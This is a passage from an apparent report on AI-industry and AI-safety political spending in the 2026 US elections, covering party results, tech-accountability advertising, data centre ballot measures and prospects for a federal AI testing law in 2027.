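In the races Public First entered, a candidate's party predicted the result better than which side of the AI debate had funded the candidate. Public First supported Democrats and Republicans for the same reason in the same year, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost. In one Florida district it backed a Republican, Scott Singer, who lost, while Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

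Much of the campaigning was also about issues other than safety rules. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which candidates or their allies paid for advertisements on tech accountability. The group had found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The usual themes were the cost of living, data centres and political favours for rich companies. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people named other issues, such as corruption and living costs. People may vote against a data centre because they worry about water bills, without ever having heard of model testing.

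The elections show that candidates could support AI safety rules and still win, though not that such support wins votes. They also show that the industry's money could not save its candidates in a bad year for their party. In October Altman himself said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's committees. He thinks they could pass a stronger law than Obernolte and Trahan's bill early in 2027, one that would make testing compulsory, require government approval for the most powerful models and override less state law.

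Such a law would still need Republican votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, four fewer than they need to overcome a filibuster. Trump would also have to sign the bill or let it become law. FAI's fellows in Republican offices may therefore matter more in 2027 than they did when Republicans controlled Congress. Public First also wanted more Republican allies in Congress, but the only one on Gage's list to win was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. He is in the Senate, where the bill would need Republican votes, but the cryptocurrency industry also spent almost $13.5 million helping him.
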